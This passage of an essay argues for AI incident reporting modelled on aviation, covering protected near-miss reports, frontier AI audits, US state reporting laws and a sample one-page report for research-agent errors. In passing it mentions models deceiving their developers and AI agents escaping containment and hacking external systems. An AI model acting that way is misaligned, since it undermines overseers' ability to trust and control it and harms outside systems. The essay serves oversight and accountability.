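Two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, therefore want a federal body, modeled on the NTSB, that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify, Common Dreams reported. Congress can already demand evidence. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation of the OpenAI incident and sent the company 16 questions. But senators also write the laws and must win elections, and a public hearing is a poor setting for an engineer to admit a mistake.

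### Keeping reports out of court

Even an investigative body with strong powers depends on people to report incidents. The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis proposes borrowing from aviation to separate AI incident reports from liability under EU law.

EU aviation law already has such a separation. Under a 2014 regulation, employers may not punish staff for most mistakes they report, and governments generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach they know about only from a report. Criminal law can still apply, and the protection ends if the person acted deliberately or seriously disregarded an obvious risk.

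The EU's AI Act offers companies no comparable bargain. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to public authorities that also enforce the act. New EU product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and they let courts order companies to disclose evidence. A frank incident report might be the best evidence a claimant could get, so a company's lawyers will probably want it as vague as possible.

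One objection is that the people harmed may need that evidence. Aviation protects reports and investigators' conclusions but leaves claimants other ways to establish the facts. This could work for AI if courts could still obtain the underlying logs. A large AI company also may not deserve the same protection as a pilot who admits to misreading an altimeter. A reasonable compromise would fully protect individual employees and researchers, but protect companies only for incidents they report promptly and completely.

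### Audits and laws that stop at the developer

An audit happens before anyone knows of a failure, so it is closer to an FAA inspection than to an accident investigation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with access to confidential information check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. They define four levels of assurance, from the best current practice to a level at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels.

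The proposal deals with several weaknesses of voluntary reviews. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Conclusions would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, and a serious incident would trigger a new review. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices.

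Some of the contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. They acknowledge the problem of auditors depending on the companies that pay them, and call for other ways to fund the work. Aviation gives a good reason to take this problem seriously, since Boeing's authorised employees checked designs for the FAA while on the company's payroll.

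Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

US states have made some reporting compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers.

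The California definition is narrow, covering only catastrophic harm, deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The July test incident injured nobody and mainly affected outsiders, so it would probably not have qualified. An agent that corrupted the results of a hundred studies would almost certainly not qualify either.

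These laws and commitments also apply to the companies that develop AI models, not to the laboratories that use them. Yet a developer may never learn about a research failure, because only the laboratory can tell that the answer was wrong. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds a similar gap in rules based on the amount of computing used to train a model, since none of them imposes duties on how the model is later used. The EU's AI Act goes further and exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

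### Why research is harder to investigate

Airlines in each country answer to an aviation authority, but no single regulator oversees science. A university employs the researcher, a funder pays, a journal publishes, and a company in another country may supply the agent. Each could require reports but assume that another will. Funders probably have the most influence, since they can attach conditions to their money. Jimenez and colleagues suggest that institutional review boards and providers of remotely operated laboratories require logged human authorisation for any physical experiment that an AI system starts. This would at least give investigators a record of who approved the experiment.

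Research errors can also take years to find, whereas an airliner crash is usually known within minutes. OpenAI could withdraw its three mathematics manuscripts within a day because readers could see the error on the page, but Chang's error went unnoticed for five years. After that long, a laboratory may have deleted its logs and the developer may have withdrawn the model. Anthropic's investigators tested their explanations by rerunning models from selected points in the transcripts, which is impossible if nobody has kept the model. Other researchers may also have built on the false result, and developers may have used it to train new models.

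King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns that AI scientists could automate error and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. He calls for a complete record of where each result came from. Jimenez and colleagues suggest that papers include such a record in machine-readable form, along with code that lets others rerun the work. They concede that journals can't currently police even simple declarations of AI use.

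It is also unclear what should count as an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. This distinction is hard to apply consistently. *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in an OECD news monitor that doesn't represent the organisation's official views, describes actual security breaches in its summary, but its explanation of the label focuses on "potential dangers". Research has even more borderline cases, because agents make and correct small mistakes all day.

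A laboratory could limit its reports to errors that got past at least one check that should have caught them, or that nearly caused physical harm or an irreversible loss. It would report a wrong average that a second agent and a researcher both approved, even if somebody noticed the mistake before publication, but not a crashed script that the agent fixed a minute later.

Researchers may still stay silent to protect their reputations, though there is some evidence that they overestimate the danger. Susan Feng Lu, Brian Uzzi and colleagues found in 2013 that a retraction reduced citations to the authors' earlier work, but not when the authors had reported the error themselves. Scientists who come forward may be better regarded to begin with, so this doesn't prove that confession is safe for everyone. The finding may also be little comfort to a doctoral student whose supervisor doesn't want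 to hear about errors. Companies face a related problem, because one that searches its records and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that never searches.

### A minimal near-miss report

A useful report could fit on one page. The imaginary example below is based on the kind of query error an expert found in SciSciGPT's work.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Extract publication data and plot citations by team size |
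| System | Model and version, date, tools and permissions |
| What went wrong | The agent capped the number of rows, so the chart used only part of the data |
| Checks that missed it | An evaluating agent approved the chart, and so did a researcher |
| What caught it | A colleague read the query two days later |
| Who relied on it | The group discussed the chart at one meeting but published nothing |
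| Records kept | Instructions, query, output and log, in storage the agent can't change |
| Change made | Software now compares the row count with the expected total |

The entry on missed checks is probably the most valuable, because other laboratories can learn from it which of their own safeguards to doubt. The model version is almost as important. If ten laboratories report the same fault in one version, the developer can look for a common cause. Each laboratory on its own might attribute the fault to bad luck.

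A shared report doesn't need to include the researcher's name or hypothesis. Pilots have no reason to hide where they were flying, but scientists may fear that a rival will take an unpublished idea. Before sharing a report, the office that receives it could remove such details, as NASA does for pilots. The office should be separate from the researchers' employers and funders, and it would need a way to ask the reporter questions before deleting the name.

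Someone also has to act on the reports. The FAA had years of reports about helicopters near Washington and did not move the route. Developers could agree to answer each serious warning within a fixed time, as the US Department of Transportation must do with NTSB recommendations, and to publish their reasons if they decide to change nothing.
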